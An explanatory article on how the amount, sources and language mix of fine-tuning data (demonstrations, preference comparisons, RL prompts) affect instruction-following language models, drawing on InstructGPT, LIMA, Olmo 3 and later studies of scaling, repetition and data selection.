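# How the Size and Language Mix of Fine-Tuning Data Shape Instruction-Following Language Models

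## What data are used to train a model to follow instructions?

An instruction-following language model takes a request in ordinary language, such as a question or an order to shorten an article, and writes a reply. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This phase, called pretraining, produces a base model. All later training is called post-training and uses far smaller datasets: demonstrations of good answers, comparisons in which someone picks the better of two answers, and prompts without answers, for which the model writes responses and a scoring system grades them.

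These sets are expensive to make. In the best-documented early case, they were almost entirely in English, although people write to the finished models in many languages. To find out how large each set has to be and how far training in English carries over to other languages, researchers vary the data and test the resulting models.

### From continuing text to answering

A base model continues text. When given an instruction, it produces whatever tended to follow such a sentence in its training data, which may be an answer, another instruction, or the rest of an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The team showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of the program's lists was for. GPT-3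 wrote four multiple-choice options, A to D, without choosing one. This is a reasonable continuation, since questions about code often come with options underneath, but it doesn't answer the question. GPT-3 did answer it about half the time, and the team chose its examples to show this behaviour clearly, so the behaviour is a tendency rather than a fixed rule.

Careful prompting helps a model follow instructions, but less than training does. A user can put a few worked examples before the request, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. Two of the OpenAI researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such opening for GPT-3, and they kept the best one. People who judged the results preferred the fully trained 175B model's answers to those of GPT-3 with this opening 71% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 without it 85% of the time.

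InstructGPT remains the clearest example of a model trained to follow instructions, because OpenAI published the size and origin of every dataset used to train it.

### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

A demonstration is one prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce such answers. In its usual form the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

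$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\phi\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The answer's $t$-th token is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The model $\pi_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. This is the same loss used in pretraining, but computed on answers instead of web pages.

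For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company, after a screening test. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) training set had 12,725 prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and OpenAI's customers wrote 1,430. Contractors had to write the first instructions because people rarely sent any to GPT-3, which handled them badly. Contractors also wrote the answers, and half of those to contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter.

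The figure of 12,725 somewhat overstates the number of distinct instructions. Some contractors wrote one general instruction with several examples, and the team turned each of these into several training items by choosing different examples to show.

The team trained the model on the set 16 times. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to get worse, which is usually a sign that a model has started to memorise, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving with further passes. This suggests that the SFT loss is an incomplete measure of answer quality. It measures how closely the model matches one particular answer, although a prompt may have thousands of good ones, and it contains no information about bad ones.

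### Comparisons and the reward model

A comparison, which many papers call a preference pair, supplies that information by recording which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to score any answer.

OpenAI's contractors saw between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, most of them from SFT models. They rated each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked them all. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward-model training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from contractors, which would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total, minus the ties, which the team dropped.

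The loss for the reward model is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, and $y_l$ is the other one. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs among $K$ answers, $K(K-1)/2$, and dividing by it stops a prompt with nine answers from outweighing one with four. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training raises the probability of the choices people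 made. The formula depends only on differences in scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

A million comparisons from 33,207 rankings provide much less information than a million separate judgements, because each answer appears in up to eight pairs and the pairs from one ranking largely repeat each other. When the team shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step fixed this. The number of prompts therefore matters when comparing the sizes of preference sets.

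The judgements are noisy too. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor to save money.

### Prompts and reinforcement learning

The last set consists of RL prompts, which need no human labels. They come with no answers for the model to copy. The model writes its own answer, which receives a score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the score comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT's RL set had 31,144 training prompts, all from customers. The model wrote about 256,000 answers during training, roughly eight per prompt, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updated its parameters.

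Training maximises the following quantity:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)\right]$$

$\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi$ is the model being trained, and $D_{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi}$ is the stream of RL prompts and that model's answers. $r_\theta$ is the reward model, whose parameters are now fixed. $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from the first stage, which is also fixed.

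The logarithm compares how probable an answer is under the new model and under the old one. Its average over the new model's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Overoptimisation occurs when the model is trained so hard against the reward model that the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

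OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so an answer loses one point of reward when it has become $e^{50}$ times as probable as before. Because probabilities multiply token by token, a 500-token answer reaches this ratio if each token becomes about 10% more probable.

In the last term, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is ordinary pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets its weight. OpenAI added this term because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension. Including pretraining text in the training recovered most of the lost performance.

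### What the three sets achieved

The main result is that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The two models share an architecture, so on this measure a few tens of thousands of prompts mattered more than a hundredfold difference in size.

"On this measure" needs some care. The judges were mostly the people who had made the training data, and the test prompts came from the same service as the training prompts, though from different customers. OpenAI checked both points. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself. The preference also does not mean that the small model knew more. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the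 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of equal size. What the data bought was behaviour that people wanted on the kind of requests OpenAI's customers sent, nearly half of which asked for open-ended writing. (Two versions of GPT-3 that the team trained on large public collections of language tasks, about a million examples each, fared worse with the same judges.)

An automatic language classifier identified over 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data as English. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the true share was 99% or more, because the classifier mislabelled some English prompts. The rest was in at least 20 other languages. InstructGPT could still follow some instructions in French and other languages, but it often replied in English.

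### How published recipes have changed

Later recipes keep the same outline but change where the data come from. One example is *Tülu 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the recipe as starting with SFT and then applying direct preference optimisation (DPO) to preference pairs. DPO trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop (*Large Language Models*, 2026). The final stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. People do little of the scoring in this recipe, because other models generate the preference pairs and RLVR does not use preferences.

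The experiments in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reuse Ai2's data for OLMo 2 1B, a small model trained following the *Tülu 3* pattern. The SFT set has 866,138 rows, and the DPO set has 378,301 pairs.

Ai2's next family has the fullest public accounts of its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists every source of prompts for two variants, Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Many of the prompts originally came from people, for instance through WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The answers in the Think set came mostly from other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For the Think model's preference pairs, the team took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model of the same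 family, Qwen3 0.6B, relying on the gap in ability instead of having the answers judged.

A test on a development version of the 7B model shows that a model can learn from the contrast between good and poor answers even when training on the good answers alone makes it worse. Further SFT on the large model's answers lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers, each paired with a poor one from the small model, raised it to 72.9. The test covered only one model and one pair of teachers.

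The prompts for reinforcement learning also changed. Most of Olmo 3's prompts come with something to check the reply against: a reference answer for a mathematics problem, test cases for a program, or a list of constraints that the reply must satisfy. For open-ended chat, another language model grades the reply between 0 and 1. The team also removed the KL penalty, as was common by then, and reported that training stayed stable without overoptimisation.

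| Recipe | Demonstrations | Comparisons | RL prompts | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022), from Ouyang and colleagues | 12,725 | 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, from 33,207 prompts | 31,144 | over 96% English |
| OLMo 2 1B data (2025), as reused in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | 866,138 | 378,301 pairs | no RL stage in these experiments | – |
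| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025), from Ettinger and colleagues | 2,268,468 | 200,000 pairs | 104,869 | 4.3% of demonstrations from a multilingual collection |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025), from Ettinger and colleagues | 2,152,112 | 259,922 pairs | 171,950 | 4.6% of demonstrations from a multilingual collection |
| NebulaExp 8B (2026), from Hao, Wu and colleagues | 3.84 million before filtering | – | 200,000 candidates | – |
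| K2-Horizon 375B (2026), from *K2-Horizon* (2026) | 330 billion tokens | used for the 3.7B and 7B models | tasks in five domains | – |

The three sets grew unevenly between InstructGPT and Olmo 3. The number of demonstrations grew by a factor of about 170 to 180, and the number of RL prompts by a factor of three to six. The number of comparisons hardly grew, though Olmo 3's cover six to eight times as many prompts. Demonstrations grew fastest once models could write them. Part of that growth is repetition. The largest block in the Think set, 752,997 mathematics examples, uses each problem 16 times with different answers, so it contains roughly 47,000 distinct problems.

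The language figures for Olmo 3 are less precise than the one for InstructGPT. They give only the share of prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection, and other sources, such as WildChat, may also contain other languages. In the preference sets, Aya's share falls to 2.0% for Think and 2.5% for Instruct. The RL sets have no multilingual source, and the team kept only English chat prompts from WildChat for them.

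K2-Horizon, built by the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, is the newest fully open family of models. MBZUAI (2026) launched it with its training data and code on September 3, 2026. For the largest model, the team reverses the usual training order. They first train five separate copies by reinforcement learning, each in one domain (search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to abstain). They then merge the copies into one model and apply SFT to repair the remaining weaknesses. The SFT stage processes 330 billion tokens, more than 3,000 times InstructGPT's total. InstructGPT's demonstrations, including prompts, contain about 6 million tokens, or something over 90 million across all 16 passes, which is the total used in this comparison. In the 3.7B and 7B models, the team uses preference pairs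 only to prevent repetitive loops, and takes the pairs from the models' own looping outputs.

K2-Horizon also makes it harder to separate pretraining data from fine-tuning data, as all these counts require. Its pretraining data include SFT-style instruction-following examples, and the stage after pretraining adds more, along with records of models working through tasks. Ai2 likewise trained Olmo 3 on instruction data and reasoning traces before post-training. The base models of 2025 and 2026 were therefore trained on many instructions with answers, and a small post-training set that is enough for one of them might not have been enough for GPT-3.

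Some developers still use human feedback. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two models from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a training stage for chat that relies primarily on RLHF, with newly collected preference data and more attention to answers that mix languages. Developers who train on data written by other models are constrained by the terms those models' owners set. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, built a family of Japanese models with SFT and DPO alone. They excluded any training data made with OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama because the terms of those models conflict, or may conflict, with an open release.

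Leading companies rarely publish figures like those in the table. Liu and colleagues note that the full development process of many state-of-the-art models is not public, and Hao and colleagues write that most post-training work withholds how the data were built and filtered. Even developers who release a model's parameters seldom release the data used to train it, according to *K2-Horizon*. Nvidia is a partial exception. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it released a collection of post-training data and the reward model it used for RLHF. Most widely used commercial models have no public count of demonstrations, comparisons or RL prompts, and no public breakdown by language.

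## How many demonstrations does supervised fine-tuning need?

The number depends on what the demonstrations teach. A base model can learn the form of a helpful answer from a hundred to a thousand examples. Skills such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software keep improving as the number of examples grows into the thousands or tens of thousands. Researchers have often measured one kind of learning and drawn conclusions about the other, which explains much of their disagreement.

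### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The case for small sets goes back to a model called LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The set contains about 750,000 tokens.

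Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. LIMA won or tied 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. Workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained by the team on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written demonstrations. Counting ties as successes makes LIMA look a little better, and GPT-4 still won outright 57% of the time, but the results were impressive for a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

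The team's explanation, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, was that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough, because a few examples can show a style.

Most of LIMA's evidence doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Alpaca's training set, for example, differs from LIMA's in who wrote it as well as in size. LIMA includes one cleaner test, in which the team fine-tuned the 7B version of LLaMA with up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the grade stayed flat. But the test used only one small model, one data source and one judge, and a judge of helpfulness can give a high grade to a fluent but wrong answer.

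### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that such a judge can prefer a much less accurate model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging instructions, still preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. On questions that require combining several facts, however, the same judge preferred the more accurate model. Helpfulness grades that stop rising as data is added therefore can't show that more data has stopped helping.

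The team then measured accuracy as the data grew. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing slices of one dataset per task, from 100 examples up to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough, and fitted the scores with a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of demonstrations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. Doubling $D$ multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$, so a larger $b$ means a smaller relative gain. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The formula gives 48.0% for 1,000 examples and 52.5% for 2,000, a relative increase of 9.5%. The table shows the same calculation for the team's other tasks.

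| Task (Llama 3 8B) | Predicted score, 1,000 examples | Predicted score, 2,000 examples | Relative gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 48.0% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 28.1% | 30.7% | 9.3% |
| Programming | 36.4% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| Following precise instructions, trained on Conifer | 55.5% | 58.8% | 6.0% |
| Following precise instructions, trained on Dolly | 42.9% | 44.3% | 3.3% |

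The last two rows share a test and differ only in the training data, so even the return on quantity depends on the source.

These fits are useful mainly for interpolation. The mathematics curve would reach 100% at around 280,000 examples, so it must flatten before then. Models trained on larger sets also received more parameter updates. Every model went through its data three times, which, given the reported batch sizes, means about 150 updates for 100 examples and 1,400 for GSM8K's full 7,500. Some of the improvement that seems to come from new examples may come from these extra updates.

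Still, the changes in errors fit both sides' results. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set.

Benchmark scores are a crude thing to fit a law to, and other researchers use the loss on held-out demonstrations. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, by Biao Zhang and colleagues (2024), combined model size and data in one formula:

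$$L(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $X$ is the model size and $D$ is again the number of demonstrations. $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model or dataset became. Doubling the data multiplies the part of the loss above $E$ by $2^{-\beta}$ at any model size. Zhang and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was much larger than $\beta$, so enlarging the base model usually helped more than enlarging the dataset by the same factor.

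In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on data from customers of their company, Baseten. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, each seen once, cut the loss by about 20% on a property-leasing task and 8% on a security task. If $E$ is negligible, those cuts imply a $\beta$ of about 0.20 and 0.08, so doubling the data would cut the loss by 13% and 5%, respectively. The percentages barely changed with model size, as the formula predicts, though three sizes and two datasets are a narrow test.

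Does steady improvement refute the superficial alignment hypothesis? Raghavendra and colleagues call it "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the original wording is too vague to refute, and they restate it as a claim about information. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

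$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\left\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\right\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it has access to the model. The program may contain compressed training examples, a few changed parameters or a prompt, so the measure puts all three ways of adapting a model on one scale. On this reading, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

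Nobody can compute $C$ exactly, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The team tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Reaching the best performance they could get from a model with only pretraining typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but after post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. So a small amount of data can improve a pretrained model a lot, and much more data keeps helping. The team offers no principled cut-off for a "short" program or a "high" score under the new definition, so the hypothesis is hard to falsify and the useful result is the whole curve of score against data.

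### Small and large sets of reasoning traces

The same argument arose again over reasoning models. A reasoning trace is a demonstration that includes the working, often thousands of tokens long, before the final answer. Two well-known recipes from 2025, s1 and LIMO, used a thousand traces or fewer. The OpenThoughts project and Ai2's Olmo 3 Think used far more.

Both s1 and LIMO started with models that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the thousand traces added to a much larger set of earlier examples. The two recipes also aim to draw out reasoning that the model can already do.

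Experiments that fix the source of the traces and the number of passes over them mostly find that more traces help, if the traces are good. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the Olmo 3 7B base model on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3 8B. They tested it on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With 16 passes over the data, increasing the number of solutions from 400 to 1,600 raised the average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. When the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the solutions, the same increase raised the score only from 20.6% to 20.8%. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3 14B for eight passes and found that it scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 with 2,500 traces and 66.0% with 20,000. The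 base model scored 14.7%, so 2,500 traces were enough for most of the improvement.

A set of demonstrations can also grow in two ways, by adding problems or by adding answers to the same problems. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) isolates the effect of adding answers by fixing both the questions and the model that answers them, whereas earlier scaling studies of synthetic data enlarged the source. The distinction matters for a collection like Olmo 3's, which repeats many of its problems with different answers.

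The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the quality and structure of reasoning data matter more than the amount, and that extra data can even hurt. This conclusion fits the experiment with the weak teacher, but it is less convincing as a general rule because most of this work concerns mathematics that the base models could already partly do.

### Repeating a small set

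A developer with few demonstrations can show them to the model many times. One complete pass over the training set is an epoch. InstructGPT was trained for 16 epochs, and people's ratings of its answers kept rising even as its held-out loss got worse. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA also got worse at predicting held-out answers as training went on, while ChatGPT's grades for LIMA's answers improved. They trained LIMA for 15 epochs and hand-picked a version from between the 5th and 10th.

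Kopiczko and colleagues tested this in a controlled comparison. They fixed the number of parameter updates at 51,200, with one example per update, so using more distinct traces meant making fewer passes over them. This time the traces came from Ai2's collection for Olmo 3, which covers mathematics, code, instructions and general conversation. The table gives average accuracy on AIME and GPQA.

| Distinct traces | Epochs | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
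|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition scored much higher than a single pass, even though the team had chosen the learning rate (the size of each update) to suit the single pass. But scores stopped rising at about the point where the model could reproduce its training traces almost perfectly, and the two Qwen models got worse with further passes.

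Repeating a less varied set of examples helped partly because the models trained this way finished more of their answers. Olmo 3 7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, against 89% after 32 epochs, and unfinished answers score nothing. Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer also worked about as well as training on correct ones, scoring higher on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and slightly lower on AIME 2025. The wrong traces may have come from harder problems, which could have helped. Still, both results suggest that the model was mainly learning how to carry out and finish long reasoning, using mathematics it had already learned. Kopiczko and colleagues also lean towards this explanation but consider the cause an open problem.

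Ren and colleagues found the same advantage with a different model. After 640 updates of 32 examples each, the model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 when trained for eight passes over 2,500 traces, and 48.0% when trained for one pass over 20,000. Their best run, which scored 66.0%, made eight passes over all 20,000 traces, using larger batches to process eight times as much data. Repetition was therefore the better use of a fixed amount of training, but new traces also helped when the amount of training could grow.

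O'Neill and colleagues' results differ from this on held-out loss but not on task ratings. On their customer tasks, replacing a second or later pass over 5,000 examples with new ones lowered the held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average, and the loss was usually lowest after two epochs. But held-out loss had misled people about InstructGPT and LIMA, and it was misleading here too, since the evaluators built for each task rated the eight-epoch models as good as the two-epoch ones or better. The study's stronger evidence against repetition is that the models got worse at other things. On IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as a word limit, one model fell from 73% at two epochs to 34% at eight.

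The safe number of passes through the data evidently varies a lot. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that some fine-tuning sets could be repeated 64 times before the model overfitted.

Repetition can also do damage that appears only after further training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained three copies of Qwen3.5 9B on the model's own correct solutions, with the same number of updates for each. The first was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, the second on 4,480 solutions once each, and the third on the same 579 problems about eight times each, but with a new solution nearly every time. All three then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one epoch of training on ordinary instruction data with no mathematics, the first model fell to 86.0%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. The third model had as few problems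 as the first, so the harm came from repeating the same solutions.

Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all the accuracy lost after a harsher version of the second stage. The loss also depended on the training method. Sheikh trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, and continued training that same adapter. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss in the ordinary stage, but not in a harsher one. The effect had the same direction in repeated runs, but its size varied almost fivefold in the harsher stage.

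### Format, breadth and new skills

Models need the least data to learn a format. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations and retrained it, the model failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test covered only ten conversations, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance alone. Format errors also levelled off after 100 mathematics examples. Together, these results suggest that a model needs tens to hundreds of demonstrations to learn a given format.

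The evidence is weaker for breadth, meaning competent answers across many kinds of task. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three sets: LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca with 52,000 examples, and 150,000 examples from Tülu 2, a mixture of many sources. They averaged scores on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, conversation and precise instructions. With the standard SFT loss, LIMA gave the lowest average for every model. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5 with LIMA, 52.5 with Alpaca and 54.1 with Tülu 2, while Mistral 7B scored 52.3, 53.2 and 63.7.

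Those sets also differ in their sources and in the amount of training. LIMA's five epochs amount to about 80 parameter updates, compared with about 1,600 for Alpaca and 2,300 for Tülu 2, so the LIMA models may have had too little training. A reasonable guess is that breadth requires tens of thousands of demonstrations, and that the benefit of adding more depends heavily on the model and the data mixture. None of these studies varied only the number of demonstrations over that range.

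The need for more data is clearest when a model is learning a new skill. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes training a model to repair real software over many steps, reading files, editing them and running tests. The model resolved 6.2% of the problems with no demonstrations and 57.8% with 60,000. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and began to level off after 48,000. The model also took fewer turns per problem, down from 115 to about 94.

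*OS-Wizard* (2026) reports a similar curve for models that operate specialised scientific software through its graphical interface, with large gains from the first slice of data and smaller ones after that. Larger models gained more from the same demonstrations. After training on the full set, the 9B model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the 4B model, and the 27B model scored 13.8 points higher than the 9B model, even though the models did not rank in order of size before fine-tuning.

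Repeating examples works much less well than adding new ones when the base model lacks the skill. Sheikh tested this with multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 7. Before this training, Qwen3.5 9B solved 0.2% of the problems within the token limit. After the same number of updates, it solved 37.9% when trained repeatedly on a small set of worked solutions and 66.3% when every solution was new. This is a single artificial task, but the two methods had performed equally well on the familiar mathematics.

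## Which mix of demonstrations works best?

The best mix resembles the requests people will make and covers them broadly. A set with those qualities can outperform one nearly eighty times its size. Too many demonstrations of one skill can weaken another, too many unfamiliar facts can make a model invent answers, and too many refusals can make it turn down harmless requests.

### Matching what people ask for

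Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with two versions of the 175B GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public data, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. Both collections consist of existing language-processing tasks, such as classification and question answering, with written instructions added. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time over the FLAN model's and 79% of the time over the T0 model's.

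InstructGPT was also trained with RLHF, so its SFT-only predecessor, trained on 12,725 prompts, is a cleaner comparison. Against that model, the FLAN model's answers won 30% of the time and the T0 model's 27%, so the model trained on the small dataset won by a wide margin even without reinforcement learning.

The team's main explanation is that the public collections contain the wrong tasks. Researchers favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also suspects that the inputs in public collections are too uniform. It tested neither explanation separately, and the SFT model had another advantage, since contractors from the same group wrote its demonstrations and judged the answers. The result is good evidence that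 FLAN and T0 prepared models poorly for the requests of OpenAI's customers, but it is weaker evidence for the team's explanations.

### Choosing a useful tenth

A developer with a large set of demonstrations can try to keep only the best ones, a process called data selection. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, start from the idea that if showing the model a worked example in a prompt makes related requests easier, training on that example should help too.

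They measure how hard a request is with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The instruction-following difficulty of a demonstration with prompt $x$ and answer $y$ is

$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

The numerator is the answer's perplexity with the prompt, and the denominator is its perplexity without the prompt. A high value means the prompt does little to help the model predict the answer.

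The method then scores every candidate demonstration and builds the training set:

1. Find the candidate's nearest neighbours in the dataset, using a model that turns each prompt into a vector so that similar prompts lie close together.
2. Sort those neighbours into clusters and take the most complex prompt from each, as rated by a separate scoring model. These prompts and their answers are the probes.
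3. Put the candidate in front of each probe as a worked example and measure how far the probe's difficulty falls.
4. Average these reductions, giving more weight to probes that are less similar to the candidate.
5. Go down the ranking from the top, skipping any candidate too similar to one already chosen, until the set is full.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to these formulas:

$$\text{ICI}_{i \to b} = \text{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \text{IFD}(y_b \mid a_i, x_b)$$

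$$\text{wICI}(a_i) = \frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{b \in B_i} \frac{1-\cos(f(x_i), f(x_b))}{2}\;\text{ICI}_{i \to b}$$

Here $a_i$ is the candidate, $B_i$ is its set of probes, and $f$ turns a prompt into a vector. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and falls as they diverge. Suppose a probe's answer has a perplexity of 10 alone, 6 after its prompt, and 5 when the candidate comes before that prompt. Its difficulty falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the candidate's influence is 0.1. The weighting favours candidates that help with prompts unlike their own, so this influence gets a weight of 0.1 if the two prompts have a cosine of 0.8, and 0.3 if the cosine is 0.4.

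Han and Huang selected 10% of each of two machine-written datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each selection. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, they report that models trained on the selected 10% outscored those trained on the full dataset in 35 of 44 benchmark comparisons.

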